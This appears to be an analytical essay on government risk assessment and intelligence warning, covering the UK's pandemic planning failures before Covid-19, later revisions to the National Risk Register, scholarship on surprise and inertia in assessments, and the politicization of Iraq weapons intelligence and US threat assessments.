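The inquiry received only two interim plans from public health agencies. One, from December 2003, was meant to be used alongside separate SARS plans that the health departments and the National Health Service (NHS) were supposed to have. The other, from 2014, covered MERS, and its authors described it as an internal document. Hallett was "not therefore satisfied that such plans ever existed."

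The plan may have existed and been lost. But if the government could not produce it for an inquiry with legal powers to demand documents, it would hardly have helped anyone in January 2020. The claim that a plan was ready also made the low figures for emerging diseases seem safer to rely on than they were, because readers were told that even a small outbreak had been prepared for. Officials could keep repeating the claim because nobody had the job of checking it. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office unit that compiled the assessment, told the National Audit Office that its remit did not include formally checking departments' emergency plans.

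### Poor plans for the expected pandemic

In February and March 2020, as the virus was arriving, officials reviewed the pandemic plans of 76 departments and other public bodies and rated 82 percent of the plans unable to meet the demands of an actual incident. The National Audit Office lists some of the gaps.

| Missing from the plan | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| Evidence of a simulation exercise in the past year | 82% |
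| Prepared messages for staff or the public | 50% |
| Measures for the loss of suppliers or partners | 41% |
| Procedures for monitoring staff absences | 37% |
| A detailed structure for managing the incident | 32% |

These faults had little to do with the choice to plan for influenza. Officials assumed in the 2019 assessment that a fifth of people would be off work in the peak weeks of an influenza pandemic. Staff absence was therefore one of the most predictable consequences of the country's top risk, yet more than a third of the plans included no way to track it.

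Some of the warnings were old. After Winter Willow, a 2007 influenza exercise involving more than 5,000 people, the government concluded that organizations needed to coordinate their plans better with those of their partners. Thirteen years later, only 9 of the 76 plans dealt mostly or fully with the loss of a supplier or partner.

The high ranking had some practical benefits. When Covid-19 arrived, the government used protective equipment it had stockpiled for influenza, although demand soon exceeded supply. A draft law for an influenza pandemic became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, and health officials adapted an existing procedure for studying the first few hundred cases of a new infection. But the ranking did not ensure that individual departments had workable plans.

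### The case for a single scenario

Katharine Hammond, who directed the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that no government could reasonably plan for everything. The British approach was to use the assessment to identify the capabilities the country needed and then adapt them quickly to events. She thought that using several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources and that her unit "did not realistically have the capacity."

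The unit's staff shortage is a better explanation for why officials did not plan for many kinds of pandemic than for why they did not plan for a second kind. In March 2019, 56 of the unit's 94 staff were preparing for a possible no-deal Brexit. The government also postponed a pandemic influenza exercise planned for 2019–20. But officials had relied on the same two disease scenarios since at least 2014, before the Brexit referendum, and one more scenario would have been a small addition to an assessment that already covered about 120 risks.

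The Cabinet Office also argued that it plans for consequences rather than causes. Hargreaves (2023), in *Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves*, explained on the department's behalf that officials take each type of consequence, such as deaths or disruption to transport, find the risk that would produce the most severe version, and use it to set a figure for planners. Influenza set the figure for deaths. It also provided assumptions about pressure on the NHS, closed schools and changes in public behavior, and Hargreaves argued that a coronavirus pandemic would also have these consequences.

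Hargreaves is right about many of the consequences. A city needs the same mortuary space for a given number of deaths, whichever virus caused them. But planning for common consequences is much less useful for prevention, because the best way to stop a disease depends on how it spreads and whether a treatment exists. Most of the consequences he lists arise after a disease has spread too widely to contain.

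The Cabinet Office told the National Audit Office that it chose single scenarios because it is easier to reduce the harm from one specific version of a risk than from a range of versions. That is true, but a detailed plan for one version may be of little use if another occurs.

### Testing the Royal Academy's advice

In January 2021 the secretariat asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the classified assessment, which no outside body had done before. The government received the resulting *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023) in September 2021, and it became public through the inquiry. The reviewers recommended using a range of scenarios for every risk. They also advised that likelihood should not be the main basis for setting priorities, because officials often cannot estimate it with much confidence, and that impact and the country's preparedness should count for more. Hallett agreed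 with both recommendations, and Walport, Vallance and Whitty all told the inquiry they supported using more scenarios.

A range of scenarios would have helped only if they had differed in ways that change what a government should do, such as how the disease spreads, whether people pass it on before they feel ill, whether a drug exists and whether contact tracing can contain it. Officials could have written up a mild, a moderate and a severe influenza pandemic and learned nothing about coronaviruses. Even if each of those four factors had only two possibilities, there would be sixteen combinations, which supports Hammond's point about capacity. But instead of writing sixteen plans, officials could look for capabilities that would be useful in most of the cases. A testing system that can expand quickly would probably be useful in more of them than a stockpile of influenza drugs.

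Officials have since taken this approach with animals, giving four diseases separate scenarios in the 2022 edition of the classified assessment because the diseases have different consequences and need different plans (extract in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Human, Animal and Plant Disease*, 2024). The same reasoning applies to human diseases.

The advice about likelihood is harder to assess. In the 2017 public register, officials put influenza and emerging diseases in the same high likelihood category. Emerging diseases ranked lower because officials estimated that they would cause no more than about 100 deaths. That estimate was far too low, so giving more weight to impact would have led the government to pay emerging diseases even less attention.

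Officials did misuse likelihood at an earlier stage, when they discarded the possibility of a coronavirus pandemic before comparing it with the other risks. The Cabinet Office told the auditors that scientists had considered a disease like Covid-19 less likely than either an influenza pandemic or an outbreak of something like Ebola, and the government's published strategies were not designed for it. Its lower likelihood did not justify leaving it out. If officials had given a coronavirus pandemic with 200,000 deaths only a 1 percent chance, the expected toll would have been 2,000 deaths, ten times the toll of the SARS-like outbreak even if that outbreak had been certain.

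Governments also need some estimate of likelihood to choose among the many imaginable catastrophes, and the reviewers did not propose dropping such estimates. Their advice about scenarios addresses what went wrong before Covid-19 much more directly than their advice about likelihood does. But officials had already described a pandemic and ranked it first, and neither piece of advice would have fixed the dozens of inadequate plans for one.

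### What had changed by 2026

In 2022, officials replaced the influenza scenario with a general pandemic scenario with an "unassumed transmission route." They listed a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection among the possible variations, and wrote that the country would need contact tracing that could expand with the number of cases.

The numbers changed much less. In the new scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5 percent of those people die, for a total of about 840,000 deaths. The 2019 influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths among 32.8 million patients, which is also 2.5 percent. Officials had removed the name of the virus but kept the fatality rate and the assumption that no countermeasures work. They also kept a separate scenario for a contained outbreak, with up to 2,000 cases and a fatality rate of 25 percent. As with SARS, patients in that scenario have visible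 symptoms by the time they can infect others, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry extract now includes a warning that failure to contain such an outbreak could lead to a pandemic.

Planning for other routes of transmission came more gradually. By July 2024 the Cabinet Office said in the online register that the government prepared for diseases that spread through the air, blood or sex, touch, food and water, or carriers such as mosquitoes, but the planning scenario still assumed a respiratory disease. A national exercise in autumn 2025 used a scenario unlike earlier pandemics so that officials would not just rehearse Covid-19 again. In March 2026 DHSC made preparing for all five routes a principle of its strategy.

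In the National Risk Register of July 2026, the UK government describes the threat as "disease X," the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen nobody has yet identified. The government gives this scenario a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years. It assumes that half of people would fall ill, but notes that the share could be higher or lower.

This wording avoids the old mistake of naming the wrong virus, but almost any severe pandemic would count as a hit for "disease X," so the term is somewhat vague, like the Welsh government's "disruption event." The UK Health Security Agency, which is responsible for protecting the country from infectious disease, decided that its own method was not suitable for a hypothetical threat. UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) instead has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. The agency adapted the influenza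 scenario from the general one in the 2025 register. In the coronavirus scenario, 100,000 people die in the first year even though testing, restrictions and a vaccine reduce the spread, so planners now have an official pandemic scenario in which countermeasures work. The agency does not yet have pandemic scenarios for diseases that spread by non-respiratory routes, and it warns that this may make respiratory diseases look relatively more dangerous than they are.

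Hallett had recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios. In an update on its response to the inquiry, the UK government (2025) promised to review how the classified assessment could give more prominence to additional scenarios. It had also begun work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a pilot to test the country's capabilities against a broader range of scenarios. A year later, officials still used the reasonable worst case as the standard for scoring risks in the public register.

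## Why do the lists change slowly, and why do warnings go unused?

British officials kept the same two disease scenarios through at least three editions of their classified assessment, although experts had told them that nobody could say how bad a new coronavirus would be. This is an example of inertia, in which an assessment keeps its old categories, order and wording after the evidence has changed. George Tenet's warning about bin Laden in February 2001 was up to date and prominent, but it led to too little action. Scholars have studied both problems since the 1960s, mostly by asking how military attacks take governments by surprise.

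### Signals, beliefs and reluctance

In the days before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Washington learned that Japanese diplomatic posts were to destroy their codes, and the FBI in Honolulu saw consulate staff burning papers. Wohlstetter argued in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that such signals look obvious only in retrospect. At the time they were scattered among several agencies and mixed with "noise," meaning information that pointed to other events, such as a Japanese advance into Siberia. Secrecy and bureaucracy slowed or blocked some of them. According to the Hoover Institution, she also found that earlier false alarms had made officials less responsive to warnings.

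In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling writes that the danger lies in "a poverty of expectations," a preoccupation with threats that are "familiar rather than likely." This applies to annual lists because the headings they keep from year to year help determine which signals analysts look for.

The CIA asked Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied how people interpret the signals they notice, to review how it had analyzed Iran before the 1979 revolution. Its analysts had believed that the Shah would use force if protests seriously threatened him, so when he held back, they inferred that the protests were not serious. Only the revolution could have refuted that belief. In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a prerevolutionary situation, and the Shah fled five months later. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, analysts similarly took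 the lack of visible weapons as a sign that the Iraqis were good at hiding them.

Jervis thought it was reasonable for analysts to rely on prior beliefs, since nobody can interpret a report without them and experts' beliefs are usually right. The harm often comes from dismissing small pieces of contrary evidence one at a time. Suppose analysts give a government a 5 percent chance of falling within a year, which is odds of 1 to 19. They then receive a report that is twice as likely to appear if the government will fall that year as if it won't. The odds should double to 2 to 19, or about 10 percent, so the government still looks safe. But after five independent reports of that kind, the odds should be 32 to 19, or about 63 percent. Analysts who dismiss each report because it doesn't overturn their view by itself will still be at 5 percent.

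Grabo, a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense for 30 years, observed in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that analysts are extremely reluctant to change a judgment once it is in print, a habit known as "pride of previous position." They are also reluctant to issue warnings, because they have to reach a conclusion long before the evidence is complete. Grabo thought that rigorous academic training could make this worse, since it teaches people not to draw conclusions from thin and conflicting data. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which returns to Pearl Harbor, treats the problem as a choice between alerting a decision maker now and waiting, which may improve the evidence but leaves less time to respond.

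Grabo also wrote that in probably every warning failure somebody had been right but had not received a proper hearing. Even if true, this is weak evidence for listening to dissenters. When opinions range widely, somebody will be right whatever happens, and looking only at warning failures leaves out the cases where dissenters predicted an attack that never came.

### Why reforms disappoint

Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that intelligence failures are inevitable because no reorganization can remove ambiguous evidence or the limits of human judgment. One of his examples is the October 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. He listed six Israeli proposals for reform, including a special intelligence adviser to the prime minister, a stronger research department in the foreign ministry and a central unit to evaluate intelligence. He gave an American equivalent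 for each, but the United States had also failed to foresee the war.

Remedies can also cause the opposite error. In 1973, officials disregarded fresh signs of war because they contradicted finished analysis that played down the danger. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, decision makers focused on the latest raw reports and neglected finished analysis, which a Senate committee found had contributed to the failure. A rule to trust one kind of source more would have helped in one crisis and hurt in the other. Betts had similar doubts about having advisers argue competing cases before a leader, because leaders who are not experts can hardly judge between experts, and the procedure strengthens wrong arguments along with right ones.

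Grabo responded to this kind of pessimism by arguing that there had nearly always been significant indications and that people could learn to assess them better. The two positions are compatible, because Betts gives good reasons to think that no reform will end surprise but doesn't show that every way of working fails equally often.

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl studied both attacks that officials prevented and attacks that succeeded. He found that prevention required precise, tactical intelligence and decision makers who were receptive to it, and he disputes the idea that warnings mainly get lost in noise. According to a review from Air University Press, he argues that officials before Pearl Harbor lacked tactical intelligence and reacted poorly to what they had, rejecting the usual view that they had enough intelligence but misunderstood it. Dahl also finds that decision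 makers often say they want strategic warning, but that it is usually too general to make them feel any urgency.

If Dahl is right, the ATA will rarely prompt anyone to act, because it offers only strategic warning. Tenet's testimony fits this well. But Dahl studied attacks, where officials need names and dates to stop a plot. A health department doesn't need the date of a pandemic to build a testing system, and British officials bought drugs and protective equipment because of a general warning about influenza. General warnings can therefore lead to action when they imply something particular to buy or build. Director Coats's statement that the world would "remain vulnerable" to disease didn't imply anything that specific.

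### How a document comes to repeat itself

The way officials write annual assessments also makes them slow to change. The easiest way to produce this year's edition is to start from last year's. ODNI requires analysts to compare major judgments with their earlier ones, which is good for readers, but it is easier to explain why a judgment has stayed the same than why it has changed. British officials kept one sentence about a national plan for SARS in the assessments from 2008 to 2019, and nobody could later find the plan.

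The need for agreement has a similar effect. The ATA gives the joint view of all the agencies, and they can agree on a general statement more easily than on a specific one. Grabo warned that a majority judgment that hides a wide spread of opinion may be dangerous. In early 2014 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, speaking for his own agency, gave a much more specific forecast about ISIL than the joint assessment did. This is only one case, but it is what we would expect if coordination removes detail.

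In Britain, fixed ownership of risks matters more. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explains that the department responsible for a subject day to day leads in identifying its serious risks. This puts the experts in charge, but it may leave nobody to propose a risk that several departments share, such as a software fault that stops airlines, hospitals and banks at the same time.

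A new risk also has to meet the threshold for entry. The UK government includes only risks that would do substantial damage at a national level. Under the earlier internal guidance, officials could leave out a risk for lack of evidence, and the most convincing evidence of an unprecedented danger may be the first disaster it causes.

A risk's score may stay the same even when officials change their estimate of its likelihood. The top of each middle likelihood band in the NRR is five times the bottom. If assessors raise the chance of a flood from 6 to 20 percent, its score stays at 4. Some of the apparent inertia therefore comes from coarse scoring, but a reader can't tell how much.

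### Five years of American headings

The tables of contents of the American assessments give a rough measure of how fast the categories change. Each edition from 2015 to 2019 grouped global threats under headings, which in 2015 were cyber, counterintelligence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, space, organized crime, economics and natural resources, and human security, which includes disease.

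| Edition | Global headings | Changes from the previous edition |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8 | Starting point |
| 2016 | 8 | "Cyber" became "cyber and technology" |
| 2017 | 9 | Emerging technologies received a separate heading |
| 2018 | 10 | Technology acquisition and economic competition received a heading |
| 2019 | 10 | Online influence and election interference received a heading; the two technology headings merged |

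In four revisions between 2015 and 2019, the agencies kept headings for all eight original subjects, changing some names slightly, and added two more. They gave election interference its own heading in January 2019, more than two years after Russia interfered in the 2016 presidential election, although they had already discussed it under cyber threats.

The next edition, in 2021, had a very different layout. It opened with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and had separate headings for Covid-19, climate change and migration. A pandemic had begun and the president had changed by then, so the headings can't show which of these caused the new layout.

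Headings are a crude measure because the text beneath them can change while they stay the same. Coats's warning about disease, for example, became more general between 2018 and 2019 under the same heading. A better study would compare the judgments sentence by sentence and record whether each one was new, stronger, weaker or repeated.

### Revision after the event

Britain's 2026 register has more visible changes. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, and the UK government gave reasons for several of the changes in its guide.

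| Change in 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|
| New risk of "digital resilience failure" | The global IT outage of July 2024 |
| New risk of a cyberattack on water infrastructure | Reported cyberattacks on the water sector |
| Revised assessment of a national power cut | The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal |
| Higher impact score for failure of the water supply | Further analysis of the effects on essential services |
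| New risks to the criminal justice system and the gas network | Concern about sudden strain on essential services |

The IT outage began when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that disabled millions of computers worldwide. In the foreword to the *UK National Risk Register 2025*, published six months later, ministers cited the outage as evidence of how widely a technology failure could affect essential services. They also announced that officials could now update risks as often as needed. But the public register had no separate scenario for this kind of failure until July 2026, two years after the outage. Officials may have added one to the classified assessment sooner.

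It was reasonable for officials to learn from the 2024 outage, and the scenario they described is much worse than that event. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* summarizes it as a shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, along with widespread failure of smartphones. But dependence on a few software suppliers was visible before the outage. If officials wait for an event to demonstrate a danger before listing it, they will be late for any danger whose first occurrence is a catastrophe.

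The power-cut entry is a better example of revision. A national blackout was already in the register, and the Iberian blackout gave officials new information about how one could spread. They still describe it as a low-likelihood risk with a catastrophic impact. One event abroad should not change the likelihood much. Suppose officials had counted two such blackouts in 1,000 years of combined experience across many countries. A third would raise the rate from about 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year, and the chance over five years from about 1 to 1.5 percent. Officials learned more about how a blackout could spread than about how often to expect one, and they learned it without Britain having one.

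Officials raised the water entry's impact score to the maximum after further analysis, and they cited no particular disaster. They can therefore revise a score without an accident to prompt them, at least for a risk already on the list.

### The case for changing little

Betts retells a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him predicting war, and he told them they were mistaken. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He missed both world wars, but if he made one forecast a year, he was right about 96 percent of the time.

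A serious argument for changing the lists slowly is that most years resemble the year before, so someone who predicts no change will usually be right. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, concluded from research on experts outside government that they can hardly beat a simple extrapolation of the present in stable periods, or random guessing in turbulent ones. An agency that rewrote its list every year to look alert would probably make it less accurate. Officials who plan stockpiles and training also need priorities that last longer than a year.

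Frequent alarms may also make people less likely to act on an agency's warnings. In the winter of 1939–40, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings the Dutch received came from inside German military intelligence and were accurate when the source gave them. After so many apparent false alarms, Grabo writes, both the French and the Dutch failed to alert their forces for the attack of 10 May 1940. In Israel, the military command thought war more likely in May 1973 than it did that October. No war came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained afterward that he could no longer argue effectively against his intelligence officers. He was right about the danger in October but could not persuade his colleagues.

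Those warnings may have been reasonable even if they were false alarms. Suppose a military alert does one unit of harm, and being caught unprepared does 20. If an alert prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of attack is above 1 in 20. When the chance is just above that, about 19 of every 20 alerts will be unnecessary, although each was the right decision. Grabo thought that in early December 1941 even a 10 percent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor would probably have led commanders to disperse the fleet.

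The same arithmetic shows why audiences tire of warnings. A minister who has responded to nineteen needless alerts will feel badly advised, even if the advice was sound. Stating a probability with each warning could help, because a minister who was told the chance was 5 percent has less reason to feel misled. Grabo argued that always presenting the worst case would destroy the credibility of warning.

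It is uncertain how often fatigue causes failures. Historians notice it when a disaster follows, as in 1940 and 1973, but seldom examine the false alarms that did no lasting harm. These cases also involve urgent alerts that forced commanders to act. Readers of an annual list can ignore a repeated warning without immediate consequences, so they may grow tired of it in a different way, or may never have paid attention.

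### Blame for the last error

Tetlock and Mellers describe how public criticism makes agencies swing between missing threats and raising false alarms. Critics accused American agencies of failing to connect the available evidence before September 11, and then of reading too much into evidence about Iraq after the invasion turned up no weapons of mass destruction. An agency that has just missed an attack lowers its threshold for warning and produces more false alarms. It then gets a reputation for crying wolf, raises the threshold again and becomes more likely to miss the next attack.

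Moving the threshold does not make analysts better at reading the evidence. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with forecasters who must distinguish stable from unstable authoritarian governments. The evidence for the two groups overlaps, so forecasters cannot avoid some errors and can only choose which kind to make. In the table's example, the strength of the warning signs follows a bell curve for each group. The centers of the curves are 1.5 standard deviations apart in the top two rows and 2.5 apart in the bottom row, where better analysis has separated them further. The last column assumes that 5 in 100 governments are unstable.

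| Forecaster | Unstable governments warned about | Stable governments warned about | Share of warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to warn | 50% | 7% | 28% |
| Quick to warn | 84% | 31% | 13% |
| Better at reading the evidence | 84% | 7% | 40% |

An agency that becomes quicker to warn identifies far more of the unstable governments, but seven of every eight of its warnings are then false. Because unstable governments are rare, even the better forecaster's warnings are wrong more often than right. Tetlock and Mellers point out that nobody knows how well real agencies perform, because the agencies have not kept the scores that would show it.

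Blame also encourages vague wording. If critics punish an agency for every outcome it failed to predict, its safest course is to write estimates that no outcome can contradict. Tetlock and Mellers give an invented but typical example in which analysts write that North Korea will quite likely continue its present policy, but that a new leadership raises the possibility of a sharp turn in either direction. Estimates this vague rarely need revision, which is one reason the lists change slowly.

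Politicians could ease the problem by saying how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. Few want to, because they would be on record as accepting some risk of missing a radiological attack on an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance for misses would require unlimited tolerance for false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers suggest that agencies calculate scores under different weightings of the two errors and let elected leaders choose the weights. This would at least separate how good the analysts are from which mistakes the country prefers.

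### Telling justified stability from inertia

An unchanged entry may be correct. The yearly chance of a large volcanic eruption hardly changes, so officials are right to repeat last year's sentence about it. Counting repeated sentences or headings therefore measures stability, but not whether it is justified. Judging that requires knowing what evidence arrived between editions and how it should have affected the estimate.

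The best evidence would be a statement, made in advance, of how far various patterns of evidence would change analysts' minds. Tetlock and Mellers propose that both agencies and their critics make such statements. For the Shah, analysts could have written that strikes in the oil fields or desertions from the army would double their estimate of the probability that he would fall. If either then happened and the estimate didn't change, the failure would have been plain before the revolution.

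Numerical estimates also allow a statistical test of whether officials update too slowly or overreact. If officials use all the information they have, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because any change they can foresee belongs in the current figure. A single risk might rise from 2 to 4, 7 and then 12 percent because of a run of bad news. But if revisions across many independent risks usually went in the same direction as the previous one, officials would be updating too slowly. If revisions usually reversed the previous one, officials would be overreacting. The test needs exact percentages from many editions, so nobody can apply it to the ATA, and the NRR's wide bands would hide most of the movement.

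Outsiders can still compare an official estimate with what other informed people thought at the time. The British estimate of about 200 deaths from a new infectious disease compares badly, because it was the same in 2019 as in 2014 despite the experts' doubts and the arrival of MERS. That looks like a failure to update, which outsiders could have pointed out before Covid-19.

The evidence on the American headings from 2015 to 2019 is inconclusive. Terrorism, cyberattacks and unconventional weapons were still serious subjects in 2019, so keeping them was reasonable. It would count against the agencies if a judgment under one of those headings stayed the same while their classified estimates changed, but only the agencies can check that. The UK government could make such checks easier by printing, beside each risk, the date of its last full review and the reason its score did or did not change.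 Without that information, readers can't tell a risk that officials have just re-examined from one that nobody has reviewed for years.

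## How does politics change what an assessment says?

In the best-documented cases, politics changed what officials told the public more than it changed what analysts concluded. Three official inquiries into the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons found no evidence that political preferences altered analysts' judgments, but all three found that officials dropped important doubts when they wrote for the public. Since 2019, disputes over the Annual Threat Assessment have mostly been about omissions, the order of topics and the treatment of officials who delivered unwelcome findings.

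### What counts as politicization

In SMU's interview *Joshua Rovner on Iraq and the Politics of Intelligence*, the political scientist defines politicization as manipulating intelligence to reflect policy preferences. Both leaders and analysts may do it. Rovner thinks the usual result is false confidence, because an estimate full of doubts doesn't help people who want to win an argument.

Politicization is easiest to recognize when the pressure is direct. According to Political Violence at Glance's *How does intelligence become politicized?*, the scholar Glenn Hastedt ranks methods of politicization by how coercive they are, and the most coercive is to overrule analysts and impose a conclusion. Politicization is harder to spot when analysts know what their superiors want to hear and adjust their assessments without being told. A senior analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told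 Senate staff that people there generally understood which assessments the Pentagon's civilian leaders would welcome, but he could not name one that anyone had changed as a result.

Officials can also mislead without changing any judgment, by publishing the alarming findings and omitting the reassuring ones, or the reverse.

Analysts' own political leanings can affect their assessments. *The Use and Abuse of Intelligence in the Public Square* (Warner, 2019) describes a Vietnam War dispute over whether North Vietnam was shipping arms through the Cambodian port of Sihanoukville. The CIA's economic analysts denied it from 1965 until mid-1970, even as contrary evidence accumulated, and changed their position only after Cambodia's new rulers produced proof. A CIA historian later interviewed some of those involved and found that they had been determined not to give the Pentagon or the White House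 an excuse to expand the war into Cambodia. President Nixon had suspected this kind of motive, and he was partly right.

### Setting priorities and changing judgments

A government is entitled to decide what its agencies study, to set the order and timing of their reports, and to disagree with their conclusions. Richard Betts even sees a good kind of politicization, in which analysts present their work so that it engages policymakers' concerns. But he insists that policy preferences must never determine the judgments themselves.

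One way to apply this distinction is to ask whether an instruction would still make sense if the answer were unwelcome. An order to cover the border first would still make sense if the report showed that the border policy was failing, but an order to show that the policy works would not.

Questions from policymakers are harder to classify. The commission that President Bush appointed to study the Iraq failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, considered it legitimate for officials to question the evidence, even when they did so because they disliked the conclusion. That seems right for a single round of questions, but repeated rounds can give officials the answer they want without anyone asking analysts to lie. Suppose analysts who re-examine a sound judgment wrongly reverse it 10 percent of the time. If officials ask for five independent re-examinations, the chance that at least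 one reverses the judgment is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent.

Officials' questions also affect how important a subject seems. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* explains that when one senior official asked many follow-up questions, the agencies usually sent out the answers in the same format as the President's daily briefing. Other readers could mistake the number of answers for a sign of the subject's importance.

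### Iraq's weapons: error and pressure

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies stated in a classified National Intelligence Estimate that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the war, investigators found no significant stocks of either kind of weapon and no attempt to rebuild the nuclear program after 1991. The WMD Commission (2005) told the President that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments.

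Much of the error about Iraq's weapons was ordinary bad analysis. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army specialists nevertheless advised that Iraq's specifications were too precise for rockets, but they did not know what comparable Iraqi, Italian or American rockets required. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

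Whether political pressure added to these errors is disputed. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their judgments on Iraq's weapons. Vice President Cheney visited the CIA about five to eight times between September 2001 and February 2003, and analysts who briefed him said he asked many questions but did not push for an answer. The committee's Democrats disagreed with the finding on pressure. The Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* described this as the only disagreement in the committee's findings on the failure.

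Both sides could cite Richard Kerr, the former deputy head of the CIA, who had reviewed the agency's work on Iraq. He told the committee that nobody had changed a judgment because of repeated questions, but he told a magazine that there had been "a lot of pressure, no question," and that officials had asked for the same paper again and again. The two statements are compatible, as the account of the CIA's ombudsman for politicization shows. He told the committee that the "hammering" on Iraq was harder than any he had seen in 32 years, yet he found no analyst who had changed a judgment on Iraq's weapons because of it.

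The Democrats' best argument was that the errors about nuclear weapons, biological weapons, chemical weapons and the means of delivering them all exaggerated the threat. If each error had been equally likely to overstate or understate the threat, all four would have overstated it only one time in 16. Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank page on the Senate findings, includes a similar objection that only political pressure could explain why every change in 2002 described a more dire threat.

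But the errors weren't independent. One senior analyst told the commission that the chemical weapons specialists had gradually been coming to think Iraq had little of a program. Curveball's reports on biological weapons changed their minds back, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other. A single false assumption, that Saddam Hussein had kept his weapons, could therefore have produced all the errors without any political pressure. Foreign intelligence services made the same mistake, but this is weak evidence against pressure, because they had exchanged reports and even analysis with the Americans.

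The clearest sign that agencies anticipated what policymakers wanted came from the Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts. Those experts correctly doubted that Iraq's aluminum tubes were for centrifuges, but the department still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its analysts reported no political pressure, direct or indirect. But the commission recorded a remark that the department did not want to say Iraq wasn't rebuilding the program just before a war.

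The commission concluded that there was no politicization, even under the CIA's broad definition, which includes shading analysis to please policymakers. That conclusion may be too firm. The department may have feared displeasing the White House or being wrong about weapons that American troops were about to face. It is hard to separate these motives through interviews, and the analysts themselves may not have known which mattered more.

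### What the public was told about Iraq

The evidence about the public version is much better. Three days after the classified estimate, the CIA's director published an unclassified paper on the same subject, and the Senate committee compared the two.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information," but probably 100 to 500 metric tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
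| Biological program | "We judge" that all key parts are active | All key parts are active |
| Aluminum tubes | The Department of Energy thinks they are probably not for the nuclear program | "Some" specialists think they are for conventional weapons |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence disagrees that their main purpose is to deliver biological or chemical agents | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological agents |
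| Reach of biological weapons | No mention of the United States in this judgment | "Including potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public. The intelligence officer in charge said he had told the author to avoid "we" because nobody knew yet whose name would be on the paper. Other officials said that naming the dissenting agencies might have given Iraq an idea for a cover story.

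These reasons could plausibly explain some of the changes. But in a 1998 public paper on Iraq, the agencies used "we" only once and still expressed doubt with words such as "probably" and "apparently." A rule about pronouns also can't explain why someone added a phrase about attacks on the United States.

The agencies were preparing a public case before they had completed their formal assessment. An official asked for the public paper in May 2002, after a White House meeting, but senators did not request the classified estimate until September. Prados, in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, cites a declassified draft of the public paper from July, before the estimate it supposedly summarized. The commission blamed a muddled process, in which staff dropped caveats while trying to make two parallel papers agree. It had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the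 intelligence (Media Matters, 2006), so it couldn't rule out a political motive at that stage.

In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons in the name of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which produces the country's main intelligence assessments. The Acronym Institute's *'Collective' Misjudgements, the Butler Report finds 'Serious Flaws'* (2004) reprints the summary of Lord Butler's official review, which found no deliberate distortion but found that the dossier left out the committee's warnings about how little intelligence it had. The government wanted a document to support its policy. The committee took responsibility for the text to keep it accurate, but its name led readers to place more weight on the intelligence "than it could bear."

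The same danger exists for any public threat assessment. Readers trust it because intelligence agencies wrote it, so a government would want it to support official policy.

### Rebukes and dismissals since 2019

On 29 January 2019, Director Coats and other agency heads presented the annual threat assessment to the Senate. They said North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons and Iran was not taking the key steps needed to build one. President Trump, who had withdrawn from the nuclear agreement with Iran, wrote the next day that intelligence officials were "passive and naive" about Iran and perhaps "should go back to school." A day later he said they had told him the press had misquoted them, though the hearing was televised and their written assessment was public.

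Press reports said there was no public hearing in 2020 because the agencies feared another outburst from President Trump. Other possible reasons are that officials can discuss more in a closed session and that the pandemic disrupted Congress from March. But the agencies had objected in January, before the pandemic reached Washington. If the press reports were right, fear of the president's reaction kept that year's edition from the public, even though it didn't change the wording of any assessment.

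The rebuke did not change the agencies' judgment on Iran. In March 2025, under Director Gabbard, whom Trump had chosen, they again found that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. *The Intelligence Community's Politicization* (Betts 2025) recounts that when reporters reminded the President of this in June, he answered, "I don't care what she said." Gabbard then said that the media had taken her testimony out of context. She did not withdraw the finding, but she changed the emphasis, stressing that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to.

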